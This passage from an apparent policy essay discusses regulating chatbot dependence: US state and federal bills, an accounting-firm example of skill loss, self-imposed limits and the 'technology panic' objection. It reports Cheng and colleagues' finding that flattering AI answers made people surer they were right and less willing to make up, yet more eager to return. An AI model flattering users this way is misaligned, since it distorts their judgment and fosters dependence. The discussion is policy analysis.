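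Banning AI flattery takes away something people enjoy. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering AI. The flattery made them more certain that they had been right and less willing to make up, but they rated the AI's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

Legislators also have to define flattery. Justine Gluck, of the Future of Privacy Forum, asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" under New York's law (Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law stops chatbots from using what a minor said about her health more than 12 hours earlier, so a pupil with dyslexia might have to explain her dyslexia to her chatbot again every day. Tech:NYC, an industry group, complains that the wording is vague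 and says safety measures should not cut children off from tools that help them learn (Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026)).

Congress may go further with the GUARD Act, which would bar under-18s from AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in April 2026. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that, before the vote, senators dropped a requirement to remind users every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human. A rival bill relies on parental controls (Nhando, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, 2026).

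All these rules concern emotional attachment, and hardly any protect skills. China's measures exclude work assistants and learning tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and Adam's Law exempts chatbots that employers provide only to their staff. A California pupil could spend her two hours a day having ChatGPT do her homework without anyone breaking the law. American law offers even less help to adults who want to cut back on chatbots.

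### Help for people who want to cut back

For someone who misses a chatbot's company, the closest equivalent to a nicotine patch would be a friend. Therapy might also help. Klaus Wölfling and colleagues (2019) treated men who were addicted to computer games or other online activities, and 69% recovered, compared with 24% of those on a waiting list. Nobody has yet run a comparable trial for chatbots. Patients would probably need to learn to use chatbots differently rather than quit, because many could not do their jobs without them.

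A chatbot could also let people set their own limits, like the phone app that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested. A law could require every large chatbot service to let users block it after a certain hour, or block personal conversations but not work. The translator would lose nothing, and Mill would have had little objection, since users would restrain only themselves. The setting would work better on the phone itself, because someone who blocked one chatbot could still open another.

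Companies can also make losing a chatbot less painful by telling users in advance. China requires this when a company withdraws a human-like service. OpenAI gave no advance notice when it first removed GPT-4o.

### Limits that competitors undo

Suppose an accounting firm wants its staff to keep the skills to check the AI's work. Each accountant finishes 10 jobs a day with AI and 8 without it. If the staff practise without AI one day a week, each finishes 48 jobs a week instead of 50, a loss of 4%. Rivals that never practise can charge less, and clients can't see the benefit of the practice until the AI makes a serious mistake, so the partners will be tempted to drop the practice day in the first bad year.

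If every firm had to do the same, clients would pay slightly more and no firm would lose business to a less careful one. Professions that license their members, such as accountants, doctors and pilots, could make unaided practice a condition of the licence. Chatbot developers have no licensing body, and Cheng's results suggest that if one developer stops flattering its users, some will prefer a rival that still does.

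Even the companies that a common rule restricts may therefore welcome it. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported Adam's Law and praised its combination of protections and access. The company may also have hoped to prevent a stricter law. But no state can protect its firms from competitors abroad, which is where Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to be greatest.

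### Whether this is another panic

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben cites a 1941 report by the American paediatrician Mary Preston that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. Television, video games and social media later caused similar alarm. Orben thinks these episodes follow a pattern. The public worries about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because earlier work was about a different device. Before they reach a conclusion, a newer device arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

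Alex Ambrose applies a similar objection to chatbots, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that takes money from technology companies. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and criticises many of them for copying age checks and bans that have not worked for social media. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

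Ambrose is right that Adam's Law copied its time limits from a kind of rule that did little in China. Legislators were reacting to a few deaths, not to evidence about what two hours a day with a chatbot does to an ordinary child. But past false alarms don't show that a new warning is wrong. In the 1950s, someone could have dismissed the warnings about cigarettes by pointing out that earlier campaigners had blamed tobacco for insanity. The evidence that people learn less when AI gives them the answers comes from randomised trials, which Preston did not have.

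The objection is harder to answer if its supporters accept that the losses are real. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. People who could write things down probably did memorise less, and hardly anyone would give up writing to get those memories back. Perhaps our grandchildren will feel the same about reading official letters. But a reader can check a written page for herself, while a tenant who can't understand the letter has to trust the chatbot about what it says. If the housing office disagrees with the chatbot, she may have no way to tell which is right.

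Orben concludes that research has to become faster and less tied to each new device. Legislators could help by building the research into their rules. Under Adam's Law, auditors will check that companies comply, but they won't test whether children become less dependent.

In the first half of 2027, New York will bar companies' chatbots from flattering teenagers, but California's corresponding rule won't yet be in effect. Researchers could test the effect of New York's law by asking teenagers in both states how often they confide in chatbots and whether they have tried to stop, once before the law starts and again in June 2027. The comparison will fail if companies change their chatbots for the whole country at once.
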